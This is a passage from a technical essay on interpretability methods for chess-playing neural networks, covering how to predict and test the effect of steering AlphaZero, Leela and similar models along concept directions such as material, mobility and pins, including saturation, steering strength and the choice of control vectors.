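Because these numbers are divided by the pawn's weight, they are only ratios, and a researcher still has to find that weight for the network under study. But the ratios can be used to test steering if one fits a separate probe for the difference in each type of piece and steers by one piece at a time. In the ordinary network, adding a queen should move the evaluation about 9.5 times as far as adding a pawn. In the Pawn-sideways network, it should move it about six times as far. The probes' labels are the same piece counts in both networks, so such a difference would have to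 come from what the networks learned about the pieces.

The table also limits how precise a prediction for the simple count can be. A knight counts for three points and is worth 3.05 pawns, or 1.02 pawns per point, whereas a rook is worth 1.13 pawns per point. So the effect of one point of "material" can vary slightly with the pieces the direction represents. Tomašev and colleagues add that piece values vary with the position and stage of the game, and that AlphaZero's games don't cover the variety of human play.

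A slope measured on one network can't be assumed to hold for another. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces the notes to a Stockfish update, which show that the engine won half of its games against itself at an evaluation of 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 in July 2022. Since that update, Stockfish has defined an evaluation of 1.00 as a 50% chance of winning, so its "pawn" no longer means an extra pawn on the board. The formula that Ruoss and colleagues used for the searchless transformer converts 1.00 to a win percentage of 59%. A researcher who steers that model needs to measure how real pawns affect its output instead of predicting a change of 100 centipawns per pawn.

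### Why a regression slope is not yet a causal one

Material and piece activity vary together. Suppose that the evaluation, before any squashing, is

y = 0.3m + 0.1a

where m is the material balance in pawns and a is a measure of activity. If a side has 0.5 more activity on average for each extra pawn, a regression on material alone gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. A regression on both concepts recovers 0.3. The fit to piece counts is of the former kind and the fit to six Stockfish terms is closer to the latter, though it can only separate material from the five other terms it includes.

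Which slope to use depends on the direction. One that changes material and nothing else should match 0.3, while one built from average differences, which carries the accompanying activity with it, should match 0.35. In the second case the agreement may even be automatic. If V is a linear function of the activations, steering along a probe's pattern until the reading rises by 1 changes V by

cov(V, ĉ) / var(ĉ)

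which is exactly the slope of V on the reading. This holds even for a network that uses only activity and ignores material. Agreement with a slope from the same positions is then no evidence that the network uses the concept.

Differences in player strength also distort the slope, because in human games a stronger player tends both to win material and to win the game. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) therefore included the players' ratings in a regression on several years of Lichess games and corrected for noise in those ratings. AlphaZero's own games mostly avoid this problem because the same program plays both sides.

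Sacrifices bias the slope downwards, since a player who gives up a piece on purpose usually gets something for it. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2015) fitted piece values to positions from the first ten moves and found that losing a rook slightly raised the predicted chance of winning. This result could come from a couple of games with a good rook sacrifice, and it doesn't mean that taking a rook off the board would help.

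The alternative is to remove the piece from the board and measure how the evaluation changes. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) describes a Stockfish command that removes each piece in turn, evaluates the position and puts the piece back. With AlphaZero, one would have to delete the pawn from all eight positions in the input, or the input would show it vanishing on the last move.

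Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* extends the idea to combinations of pieces. The method removes many subsets of the pieces, evaluates what remains with Stockfish 17.1, and averages how much each piece adds to White's chance of winning. In one rook endgame, a free white rook contributes 0.56 for its side and a trapped black rook only 0.32 for its own, though both count as five points of material. In another position, a white pawn lowers White's chance of winning because it blocks a checkmate. We should therefore not expect even a perfect material direction to raise the evaluation by the same amount in every position.

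Removing a piece is a real intervention, but it takes away the piece's moves and threats along with the material. When the resulting position is illegal, Spinnato first changes the side to move and, if the position is still illegal, assigns a 50% chance of winning. Both substitutes would distort a slope, so it is better to leave such positions out of a steering test.

### Saturation

AlphaZero's value head ends with v = tanh(y), where y can be any number. Suppose that an extra pawn adds 0.3 to y. In an equal position, y goes from 0 to 0.3 and v from 0 to 0.29. In a won position with y = 2, the same pawn moves v from 0.964 to 0.980. The effect on v is 18 times smaller because the slope of tanh is 1 − v², which falls from 1 in an equal position to 0.07 at v = 0.964.

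One of Spinnato's examples shows the same pattern. With two white rooks against a black queen, White's winning chance is 50%, and removing one rook lowers it by 22.3 percentage points, to 27.7%. If Black has no queen, removing that rook lowers it by only 1.4 points, from 99.7% to 98.3%.

An average change in v over many positions thus depends heavily on how many of them are already decided. Two test sets could give very different results for the same direction. It is better to measure y, the number that enters the tanh. If the software returns only v, one can recover it from

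y = ½ ln((1 + v) / (1 − v))

though rounding makes this unreliable when v is close to −1 or 1. Since (1 + v)/2 is the expected score, y is half the log-odds of that score. For Leela's three outputs, the corresponding measure is ln(P(win)/P(loss)), with the draw probability reported separately.

A piece's value still varies after the squashing is undone. Spinnato's rook is worth about 260 centipawns with the queen on the board and 475 without it, a large difference but far smaller than the sixteenfold one in winning chances.

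AlphaZero's network also had less training data on very lopsided positions, because in 80% of its self-play games a resignation rule ended the game once a side's expected score fell to 5%. That score corresponds to v = −0.9 and y = −1.47, or about five pawns behind if a pawn is worth 0.3 in y. It therefore makes sense to estimate the slope and test the steering on closer positions.

### Choosing the steering strength

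A steering strength of α = 5 means little by itself, because activations differ in size between layers. In a two-billion-parameter language model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the norm of the activations was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. A fixed set of steering coefficients, scaled by the norm, therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and the model's output lost coherence.

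One common choice is to set the vector's length to a fraction η of the activation's norm, α = η‖**h**‖. This shows how large the disturbance is compared with what is already there, but it has no connection to pawns. For a numerical prediction, one can choose α so that the probe's reading rises by one pawn:

α = 1 / (**w**·**u**)

Changing the probe's output by one pawn along the probe direction takes a vector of length 1/‖**w**‖. If ‖**w**‖ is 0.1 and the activation has a norm of 100, the vector has length 10, so its length relative to the activation's norm is η = 0.1. Reporting both the shift in pawns and η is useful because "one pawn" sounds modest even when it takes a vector as long as the activation.

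A one-pawn rise in the probe's reading can also correspond to more than one real pawn. With an ordinary least-squares probe whose r² is 0.5, each additional real pawn raises the reading by only 0.5 on average, because the slope of a least-squares prediction on the true label equals r². Raising the reading by a whole pawn then corresponds to adding about two real pawns, so a correct direction would seem to move the evaluation twice as far as predicted. An L1 penalty shrinks the weights and can make the discrepancy larger. Measuring how much the reading rises per real pawn on positions held out from the fit, and steering by that amount, corrects for this.

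A separate check is to compare the length of the steering vector with the size of the changes that real pawns make to the activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made a similar comparison for two language models, one turning present-tense verbs into the past and the other translating English into Spanish. They gave each model prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones, and measured the difference in activations. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference. At full length, they had 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the activations in all the later layers with those from the correct prompt. At the length of the median difference, they had only 0.7% and 1.7% of that effect.

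The chess version of this check is simpler. Let **h**⁺ be AlphaZero's activation for a position with a certain pawn and **h**⁻ the activation for the same position without it. Later blocks receive only this activation, so replacing all of **h**⁻ with **h**⁺ must reproduce the evaluation of the position with the pawn. (Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at only one token, so the other tokens still carried the old information.) The length ‖**h**⁺ − **h**⁻‖ provides a natural scale for steering, and the change in evaluation provides a target. If a material direction reaches the target only at thirty times that length, the vector is doing something other than adding a pawn.

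### Dose-response curves

Researchers vary the strength α in small steps and plot the change in output, because a match with the prediction at a single strength could be a coincidence. For material, α might range from minus two pawns to plus two, and the predicted change would be a straight line with slope β.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measures the difference between two logits, a language model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. It also reports the share of inputs that move the wrong way. In chess, this share would quickly reveal a mistake about the side to move, whose effects can cancel out in the average.

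Adding and subtracting should have equal and opposite effects as long as the first-order prediction holds. To test this, one can split the response into two parts:

odd part = [y(α) − y(−α)] / 2
even part = [y(α) + y(−α)] / 2 − y(0)

The linear effect appears only in the odd part. The even part begins with a term in α², so it measures the curvature even when β is unknown. The linear range ends roughly where the even part is no longer small compared with the odd part, or where the odd part stops growing in proportion to α. Some asymmetry is likely in AlphaZero even at moderate strengths. A unit at zero can rise but not fall within the normal range of 0 to 15, so clipping the steered activations to that range removes part of a subtraction. The researcher should then recalculate the probe's reading after clipping.

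At larger strengths, the response may depart from what the gradient predicts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of personality traits in a language model peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the text fell steadily. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified language model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) found that the overall probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, but most individual words become more likely up to some strength and less likely after it. Results from eleven language models were largely consistent with this analysis.

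The same mathematics applies to a value head with three outputs. Suppose that steering adds the most to the win logit, less to the draw logit and the least to the loss logit. Then P(win) always rises and P(loss) always falls, but P(draw) rises and then falls if the starting position is bad enough. We would expect this from added material, which can turn a lost position into a draw and then into a win. A peak in ln(P(win)/P(loss)) is therefore suspicious, but a peak in P(draw) is not a sign of damage.

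Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that prediction error grows with α² near zero. One might take this as evidence that steering breaks the network, but some increase is unavoidable. If the evaluation correctly predicts the average result, shifting it by δ raises the expected squared error by δ², whatever causes the shift. Other measurements are more useful for detecting activations outside the normal range:

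- The length of the steered activation, or the share of AlphaZero's units below 0 or above 15, compared with real positions.
- The policy head's probability on illegal moves. AlphaZero's policy head has 4,672 possible outputs, most of which are illegal in any given position, and software normally discards those before play.
- The variation in evaluation between positions. In a transformer with layer normalisation, a large enough vector overwhelms the original activation, so the output eventually becomes the same for every input.

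Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, used legality as their measure of success in a chess experiment. Their network was a 12-layer language model that predicts the next move from a list of moves and has no value head. They trained linear probes to read which piece stands on each square, then subtracted a probe direction to erase the piece that the model wanted to move. The length of the vector was η times the norm of the activation after normalisation, with η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. On 500 games, the edit succeeded 92% of the time with a well-chosen strength, such as 0.3. The workable range was narrow, and its centre shifted with the move number x according to

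H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

so it was about 0.56 on the first move and 0.30 by the tenth. Davis and Sukthankar attribute the shift to the growing length of the input. AlphaZero and Leela have an input of fixed size, so the formula should not carry over, but the best strength could still vary between openings and endgames for other reasons.

### Why mobility gives a weaker prediction

Material has a natural unit, the pawn, and a researcher can change it by exactly one pawn on the board. The fitted piece values also give the expected proportions between the effects of a pawn, a knight and a queen. An evaluation shift of half or twice the expected amount is therefore a meaningful discrepancy.

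Mobility has no such unit. Stockfish's score depends on how its programmers chose to reward attacked squares, and a different engine could rank the same positions differently. The practical choice is to steer by one standard deviation and compare the change in y with the weight from the regression on standardised terms. But the standard deviation depends on the set of positions, and the expected effect changes with it. Both will be larger for sharp middlegames than for blocked positions.

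It is also hard to find a change to the board that gives a better slope. Moving a bishop to an open diagonal raises mobility but may also create a threat or expose a pawn, and adding a piece changes material. A researcher could compare positions with equal material and similar threats but different mobility, though the result would still depend on which other features they thought to match. For mobility, it is reasonable to predict a positive effect of roughly the size the regression gives, with much wider error bars than for material.

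## Does amplifying a concept change AlphaZero's play?

To test whether their vectors influence AlphaZero's play, Schut and colleagues used a form of steering they call concept amplification. They pushed the network's activations towards a concept and counted how many chess puzzles it then solved. Among published experiments on AlphaZero itself, this comes closest to steering an evaluation, although they measured the network's moves rather than its evaluations.

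### The amplification experiment

The puzzles come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions for testing how well chess engines handle particular kinds of plan. Its themes include knight outposts, advancing the pawns on one wing, and bringing queens and rooks to the seventh rank. Each theme has 100 positions, each with a set of solution moves that apply the theme.

To amplify a concept with vector **v**, Schut and colleagues replace the activation **z** with

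**z′** = (1 − α)**z** + αβ(‖**z**‖ / ‖**v**‖)**v**

The factor ‖**z**‖ / ‖**v**‖ scales the concept vector to the length of the activation, and β, set to 0.01, then shrinks it. The number α controls how much of the original activation the concept vector replaces.

They did this at layers 18 and 19, at the end of the trunk, and at layer 23, inside the policy head. In the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say they focus on late layers because concepts there tend to be more complex and more likely to influence the policy.

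A puzzle counts as solved if the move that the policy head rates highest is in the solution set. If A is the share of puzzles solved without amplification and Ã the share solved with it, the reported result is the relative change:

(Ã − A) / A

Going from 50 solved puzzles to 55 is thus a 10% improvement, while going from 10 to 15 is a 50% improvement.

Amplifying a concept could increase the number of puzzles AlphaZero solved, and vectors with higher test accuracy produced larger improvements. Schut and colleagues conclude that test accuracy is a good indication of how well a vector captures the meaning of its concept. They plot the improvements but don't state their size in the text.

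The link with accuracy is the most persuasive part of the result, because if any disturbance of the activations helped AlphaZero with these puzzles, it should not matter how well the vector predicts the concept. But if the accurate vectors belong to different themes from the inaccurate ones, the curves may partly reflect which themes leave AlphaZero the most room to improve. Schut and colleagues also don't say whether the puzzles they used to test steering were separate from the positions they used to fit the vectors. If they overlapped, a vector with up to 16,384 weights could have picked up details of particular puzzles.

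With 100 positions per theme, small improvements are also hard to tell from chance. Suppose AlphaZero solves 50 puzzles without amplification, and amplification leads it to solve eight new ones but fail three it had solved before. This is a relative improvement of 10%. But if each of the eleven changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

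### Shrinking the activation as well as adding to it

The formula does two things at once: it adds the concept and shrinks everything else. With β = 0.01, the part it removes is 100 times as long as the part it adds:

| α | Original activation kept | Concept added, relative to the original | Concept added, relative to what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
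| 0.9 | 10% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.99% | 99% |

Shrinking the activation may affect the choice of move less than one would expect from these numbers. AlphaZero's later layers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. If they had no constant terms, multiplying the activation by 0.9 would multiply every move's score by 0.9 and leave the top move the same. Only the last column of the table would then matter. But the real layers do have constant terms, which don't shrink with the activation. At α = 0.9, the activation is multiplied by 0.1, so the constant terms count for ten times as much relative to the position as usual. That could change the move even if adding the concept had no effect.

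Shrinking only one part of the activation can have a large effect. In an informal experiment on a transformer that predicts chess moves, its developer divided the final activation of the king's token by ten. Where the probability of a king move had been above 10%, it generally fell below 1%. Apart from positions where only the king could move, the main exception was castling, which often kept a probability above 20%. The developer attributes this to the fact that castling also moves the rook, whose token was unchanged.

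Even uniform shrinking is a serious problem for an evaluation. Without constant terms, y, the input to AlphaZero's tanh, would shrink along with the activation. In a won position with y = 2, setting α to 0.1 would lower y to 1.8 before the concept has any effect. If a pawn is worth 0.3, that drop is equivalent to losing two-thirds of a pawn. To offset it, a concept vector 1% as long as the activation would have to be worth almost seven pawns. A researcher who used the formula to add material might find that it made winning positions look worse and losing ones look better, even if the material direction was perfect. Plain addition, **h** + α**u**, avoids this because it doesn't shrink **h**.

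Two controls would separate the effects. One sets β to zero, which keeps the shrinking but leaves out the concept. The other replaces **v** with a random vector. The 2023 paper reports neither. Its appendix compares solve rates for several values of β on two themes, but includes neither β = 0 nor the solve rate without steering. (The first column is labelled 0.05, apparently a misprint for 0.005.) The paper does use random vectors, but in a separate test of whether a concept can be taught.

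Because **v** is sparse, the random control vector should have the same number of nonzero weights. A random vector of the same length but with no zeros would disturb individual units much less. In an activation with 16,384 numbers, a typical entry is about 1/128 of the activation's total length, or 0.8%. A vector 1% as long as the activation can therefore more than double a typical entry if all its weight is on one unit, but if the weight is spread evenly, it changes each unit by only about 1% of its typical size.

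A random vector used for comparison should also stay within the range of directions that real positions produce. Across 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, Schut and colleagues found that the activations at layer 19 span only 8,269 of the 16,384 possible dimensions. In the 256-number layer of the value head, they span just 88. On average, about half of a random vector's squared length at layer 19, and about two-thirds in that part of the value head, would lie in directions that never occur in those games. If such a vector had a different effect from a concept vector, that might be because it was unnatural rather than because it lacked the concept. Building random vectors from the differences between real activations can reduce this problem.

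The main text of the 2025 version omits the amplification experiment and leaves the validation on labelled concepts to the supplement. Its evidence that concepts are useful comes from a teaching experiment. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final one about the best move in positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it to imitate the final network's policy on some of these positions, then tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, a kind of baseline that the amplification experiment lacks. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that took between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. However, the teaching experiment uses the concept vector only to select positions and never adds it to an activation, so it can't show whether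 the network itself uses that direction.

### From better moves to a predicted evaluation

Even with perfect controls, an increase in puzzles solved would not show whether amplifying a concept changes AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Amplification at layer 23 can't change the evaluation, because the policy and value heads have already separated. At layers 18 and 19, the altered activation would also reach the value head, so recording that head's output would have required no additional steering.

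Layer 23 also allows a rather shallow kind of success. AlphaZero's policy head ends with a convolution, which only computes weighted sums. If layer 23 feeds directly into it, as its size suggests, the added vector changes the score of move m by

αβ‖**z**‖(**w**ₘ·**u**)

where **w**ₘ holds the weights for that move and **u** is the concept vector scaled to length 1. Apart from the overall size, this is the same in every position. A vector that always favours f4–f5 and g4–g5 could solve more puzzles about advancing pawns on the kingside, whether or not AlphaZero understood when to advance them. At layers 18 and 19, further nonlinear layers follow, so the effect can depend more on the position.

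The themes also differ from material and mobility in that each is carried out through particular moves, while having an extra pawn doesn't favor any particular move. Adding a pawn's worth of material to the activations could raise the evaluation by the predicted amount and still leave the best move unchanged in nearly every position. If the moves didn't change, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether the evaluation depends on material.

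Testing whether play improves is also different from testing whether the evaluation shifts as predicted. The experimenter already knows that every puzzle in a set shares a theme, and amplification passes this knowledge to the network. An improvement is good evidence that the direction can influence the move, but there is no reason to expect a given α to lead to a particular number of solved puzzles. For material, one can predict whether the evaluation should rise or fall, and by roughly how much.

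Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela T82 along concept vectors at different layers to see whether it solved more puzzles. They chose the best strength, positive or negative, on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. This guards against choosing a strength that happens to suit the test puzzles. For gradient steering, they also used 50 random vectors as a baseline. But because the strength can be negative, subtracting a concept counts as a success if it solves more puzzles. A test of how steering affects the evaluation would have to fix the sign beforehand.

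### Steering other chess transformers

Experiments on the human-like Maia-2 gave clearer numbers than those on AlphaZero and included a random control. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express an activation as a combination of a few active features out of 16,384. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activity distinguished positions with the concept from those without it. They then multiplied up to 20 of the top features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into an activation and ran the rest of Maia-2 on it.

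The test positions again came from the set where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but not at high ones, and the best move also had to address the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece. Jiao and colleagues chose the number of features and the factor on training positions and measured the effect on others:

| | No steering | Random features | Concept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
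| Best move, ratings 1800 to 1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% |

The last two rows cover only the rating levels at which the unsteered network had not yet settled on the best move. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

Random features are a useful control because converting an activation into features and back introduces errors, which affect both kinds of steering. But this control may be too weak. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero in any given position, so multiplying them by 20 changes nothing. The features that Jiao and colleagues selected for a concept are much more likely than random ones to be active in positions that contain it. Some of the gap between 16.3% and 42.7% could therefore come from a larger change to the activation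 rather than a more relevant one. Making the change the same length for both kinds of steering in each position would settle this.

Maia-2's value head takes the same vector of 1,024 numbers as its policy head, so the steering changed the input to both. Jiao and colleagues found that passing activations through the autoencoder without amplifying anything closely preserved the network's predicted win rates, but they did not report how amplification affected those predictions.

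Jenner and colleagues intervened on Leela T82 to study whether the network looks ahead. Their main experiments concern the policy, but an appendix extends the results to the value head, probably because the two share a trunk. They did not steer along directions for material or mobility.

In the newer Leela network BT4, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found features that would suit a test of the evaluation. They approximated the network's layers with sparse replacements, which again express the computation through a limited number of active features. To steer, they add a multiple of what a feature contributes to the activation:

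**h̃** = **h** + α(a**W**)

Here a is how active the feature is and **W** is its direction. Lin and colleagues use α = −1, which removes the feature's contribution. This gives the steering strength a natural scale, because the feature's own activation sets the size of the change. They measure the effect on the output by the change in a move's probability. In one position, where White could give checkmate with the queen, BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. By removing features, they found that BT4 underrated the mating move because it gave too much weight to defence around the pawn on g2.

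Two of their features in a late layer track the evaluation. One tends to be active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. When the first is active, the value is above 0.8 in 89.9% of cases, but the feature is active in only 41.6% of the cases where the value is that high. The corresponding figures for the second are 83.1% and 77.7%. These are correlations, like the accuracy of a probe. Removing the high-value feature from all 64 squares and checking the win, draw and loss probabilities would test whether the value head relies on it.

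## Is the effect specific to the concept?

When adding a material vector raises the evaluation, the network may be responding as if the side to move had more material, or as if it had some other advantage. If the effect is specific to material, the reading for material should rise, the readings for other concepts should stay the same, and the evaluation should change only as much as the extra material would justify.

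Testing whether steering changes only the intended concept requires a second set of probes, fitted several layers after the steered one. At the steered layer, the reading of any concept j changes by α(**w**ⱼ·**u**), where **w**ⱼ is its probe's weight vector, regardless of what the rest of the network does. Removing the part of **u** that lies along the other probes' weights keeps those probes' readings unchanged, but later layers could still respond as if another concept, such as mobility, had changed too.

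By the same formula, when a probe direction has been converted into a pattern, the reading of another concept, ĉⱼ, changes by cov(ĉⱼ, ĉ) / var(ĉ) for each unit of the intended concept. Steering along a material pattern therefore raises the mobility reading by as much as it usually rises with the material reading, and leaves it unchanged only if the two readings are uncorrelated.

### Why chess concepts are hard to separate

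Stockfish 8's terms overlap by definition. Imbalance compares the numbers of each type of piece, which also determine material. King safety depends partly on how many pieces attack the squares around the king, so it improves when the opponent loses an attacker. Sandmann and colleagues note that material dominates the total, so a direction labelled "total" may be little more than a material direction.

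Smaller terms have the opposite problem, since a little material mixed into their directions can outweigh their own effect. For example, an extra pawn might add 0.3 to y, the evaluation before squashing, while one standard deviation of mobility adds 0.1. If a vector that adds one standard deviation of mobility also adds a third of a pawn, y rises by 0.2, and half of the rise comes from material. In a network that ignores mobility, the same vector would still raise y by 0.1, which is what a researcher would expect from a network that uses mobility.

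Something similar may have happened when Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's choice of move. Many concepts with no direct link to safe play also helped Leela solve more puzzles than random vectors did. They attribute this to correlations between those concepts and the types of move common in puzzles. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Material separated captures almost perfectly. Concepts that separated a type of move more clearly also tended to steer better, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of success.

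They then fitted a line to the 27 concepts unrelated to safety, to predict how well a concept steers from how strongly it marks move types. Three of the four safety concepts steered better than predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation from the line. For the evaluation, one could similarly predict each concept's steering effect from its correlation with material, then look for concepts that depart from the prediction.

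### Pins in the searchless transformer

The most direct test of whether an effect on a chess network's predicted value is specific to the concept concerns absolute pins. A piece is in an absolute pin if moving it off a line would expose its own king to an enemy bishop, rook or queen. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer, trained on Stockfish's scores, represents these pins.

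A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines did. Two of them, probes on the board input and with random labels, are the controls that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. The board-input probe can detect pins only approximately, because it computes a weighted sum of piece locations, while a pin depends on at least three pieces and the squares between them. The study adds a probe on an untrained network to measure how much of the performance comes from the architecture, since even random layers combine the inputs in ways that can help a probe.

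The study then shifted the network's activations along the mean difference between positions with and without a pin. This changed the network's value prediction. Alone, that result would look like evidence that the network uses its representation of pins.

A placebo direction made that reading doubtful. It represented a broader concept, the geometric alignment of a king with a sliding piece (a bishop, rook or queen), and was nearly orthogonal to the pin direction. Yet at equal magnitude it changed the predicted value more than the pin direction did. The effect was therefore not unique to the pin direction, and it was not especially large for a direction related to kings and sliding pieces.

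The two vectors can act on the same parts of the computation even though they are nearly orthogonal. To first order, a vector's effect on the evaluation depends on its angle to the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 1), the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal effects. The placebo may also change the pin probe's reading, because a probe's weights usually differ from the mean difference.

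The study also scored each legal move separately and found that steering rarely changed the recommended move, although it often moved the predicted value into a different output bin. A change of bin can be very small, since each of the network's 128 bins covers 0.78 percentage points of winning chances, or between eight and nine centipawns near equality. If three moves have winning chances of 55%, 52% and 48%, and steering lowers all three by five points, every prediction changes bin but the ranking stays the same.

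A pin should affect the choice of move more than an extra pawn does, because a player can often attack the pinned piece again or move to a square it no longer defends. The stable moves are therefore evidence that the network did not behave as if there were a new pin, but they don't show that the change in value was spurious.

In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, patching had its largest effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy may therefore miss the one where steering works best. Choosing the layer with the largest effect is also risky, because the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. The control vectors should therefore get the same search over layers and strengths.

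### What each control excludes

The usual controls rule out different explanations for a change in the evaluation:

| Control | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do it | The vector contains some material |
| Random vector that varies like real activations | Any realistic disturbance would do it | A related concept causes the effect |
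| Vector fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting method or choice of positions causes it | A concept correlated with the labels causes it |
| Placebo direction | That particular related concept would do as well | Some other related concept causes it |

A small example shows how little it takes to beat random vectors. Let the evaluation depend only on material, along a unit vector **m** in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the size of the searchless transformer's activations. A researcher has a mobility vector

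**u** = 0.1**m** + 0.995**n**

where **n** also has length 1, is orthogonal to **m** and has no effect on the evaluation. The network ignores mobility entirely. But a random unit vector has a component along **m** with a standard deviation of only 1/√1024, or about 0.031. The mobility vector's component of 0.1 is 3.2 times that, so its effect is larger than those of more than 99.8% of random vectors. In AlphaZero's 16,384 dimensions, a component of just 0.025 would be enough.

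Random vectors are weak controls because they rarely point towards anything the network uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore recommends random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. In a chess network, these would vary along the directions for material and game phase as much as real activations do, which makes them a stricter control. The paper also recommends that if the control is the difference between two real activations, neither should be the current one, because subtracting the current activation changes the output more.

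Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of control matters in a language model, Qwen3-14B. They tested a mean-difference vector meant to make the model less inclined to go along with a user's mistaken views. Its effect on their scale was 4.23, which they compared with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

| Control vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors with a larger effect than 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector |
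|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mean difference with randomised signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The tested vector beats ordinary random vectors easily but the other two kinds of control only narrowly. After correction for the three comparisons, its advantage over the sign-randomised vectors is not significant at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues set in advance.

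However, that failure is ambiguous. To make a sign-randomised vector, they took the difference in activations for each pair of examples, flipped its sign at random and averaged the results. Flipping the signs was supposed to remove the concept, but a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The four that beat the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they pointed in much the same direction.

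Luo and colleagues show that one can predict this overlap from the individual differences **d**ᵢ and the unit vector **ū** along their average. The standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(**d**ᵢ·**ū**) / rms(‖**d**ᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. The worst case is close to a common design in chess, pairs of positions that differ only by one piece. If removing a rook changed the activations by the same vector **d** every time, then averaging +**d** and −**d** in any proportions would give a multiple of **d**. Rescaled to full length, every control would be either the rook vector or its exact opposite. Real pairs vary more than this, but A should be reported with any such control.

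Shuffling the labels may also leave no vector to steer with if the probe is sparse, because an L1-penalised probe fitted to random labels may set all its weights to zero. That result is a good sign for the original probe's accuracy. To get a control vector, one can relax the penalty until the shuffled probe has as many nonzero weights as the original.

The number of control vectors also limits the conclusion. If k of B control vectors do at least as well as the tested one, the p-value is

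p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 control vectors, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 4.8%. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 per comparison in its language model experiments, so it treats the comparison with their upper tail as descriptive. Across 109 settings, its steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while the averages for random vectors, shuffled-label vectors and vectors matched by their side effects were all close to zero. Random vectors should average close to zero even if each has a large effect, since a vector and its opposite are equally likely, so the spread of the individual effects is a more useful comparison.

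### Equal length or equal disturbance?

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a network to very different degrees. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled each vector until it changed the model's output by the same amount on unrelated prompts, and then compared the vectors' effects on the behaviour of interest. They measured the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical.

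For pins, unrelated positions could be ones without bishops, rooks or queens, where neither a pin nor an alignment with a slider can occur. Imagine that a pin vector and an alignment vector of equal length shift the predicted winning chances as follows:

| | Positions with sliders | Positions without sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Pin vector | 4 points | 1 point |
| Alignment vector | 6 points | 3 points |

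At equal length, the alignment vector has the larger effect. Tripling the length of the pin vector makes the two equally disruptive in positions without sliders. If effects grow in proportion to length, the pin vector then shifts positions with sliders by 12 points, compared with 6 for the alignment vector, which reverses the ranking. The larger placebo effect in the pin study comes from comparing vectors of equal length, and matching them by side effects instead could strengthen or overturn that result.

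This kind of matching has to use something other than the effect under test. If a researcher scaled all vectors to change the evaluation equally on ordinary positions, there would be no difference in effect left to compare. In a network with policy and value heads, the researcher could instead match vectors by how much they change the policy on unrelated positions, but this works poorly for material. A vector that adds a pawn may hardly change the policy, so matching it to the others could make it far too long.

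### Steering every concept and measuring every other

A single placebo tests one alternative. A fuller check steers along each concept in turn and records every concept's reading at a later layer, together with the evaluation. The invented numbers below continue the example in which a pawn adds 0.3 to y and one standard deviation of mobility adds 0.1:

| Vector added | Material reading | Mobility reading | Change in y |
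|---|---|---|---|
| Material, one pawn | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.31 |
| Mobility, one standard deviation | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.22 |
| Random, same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.02 |

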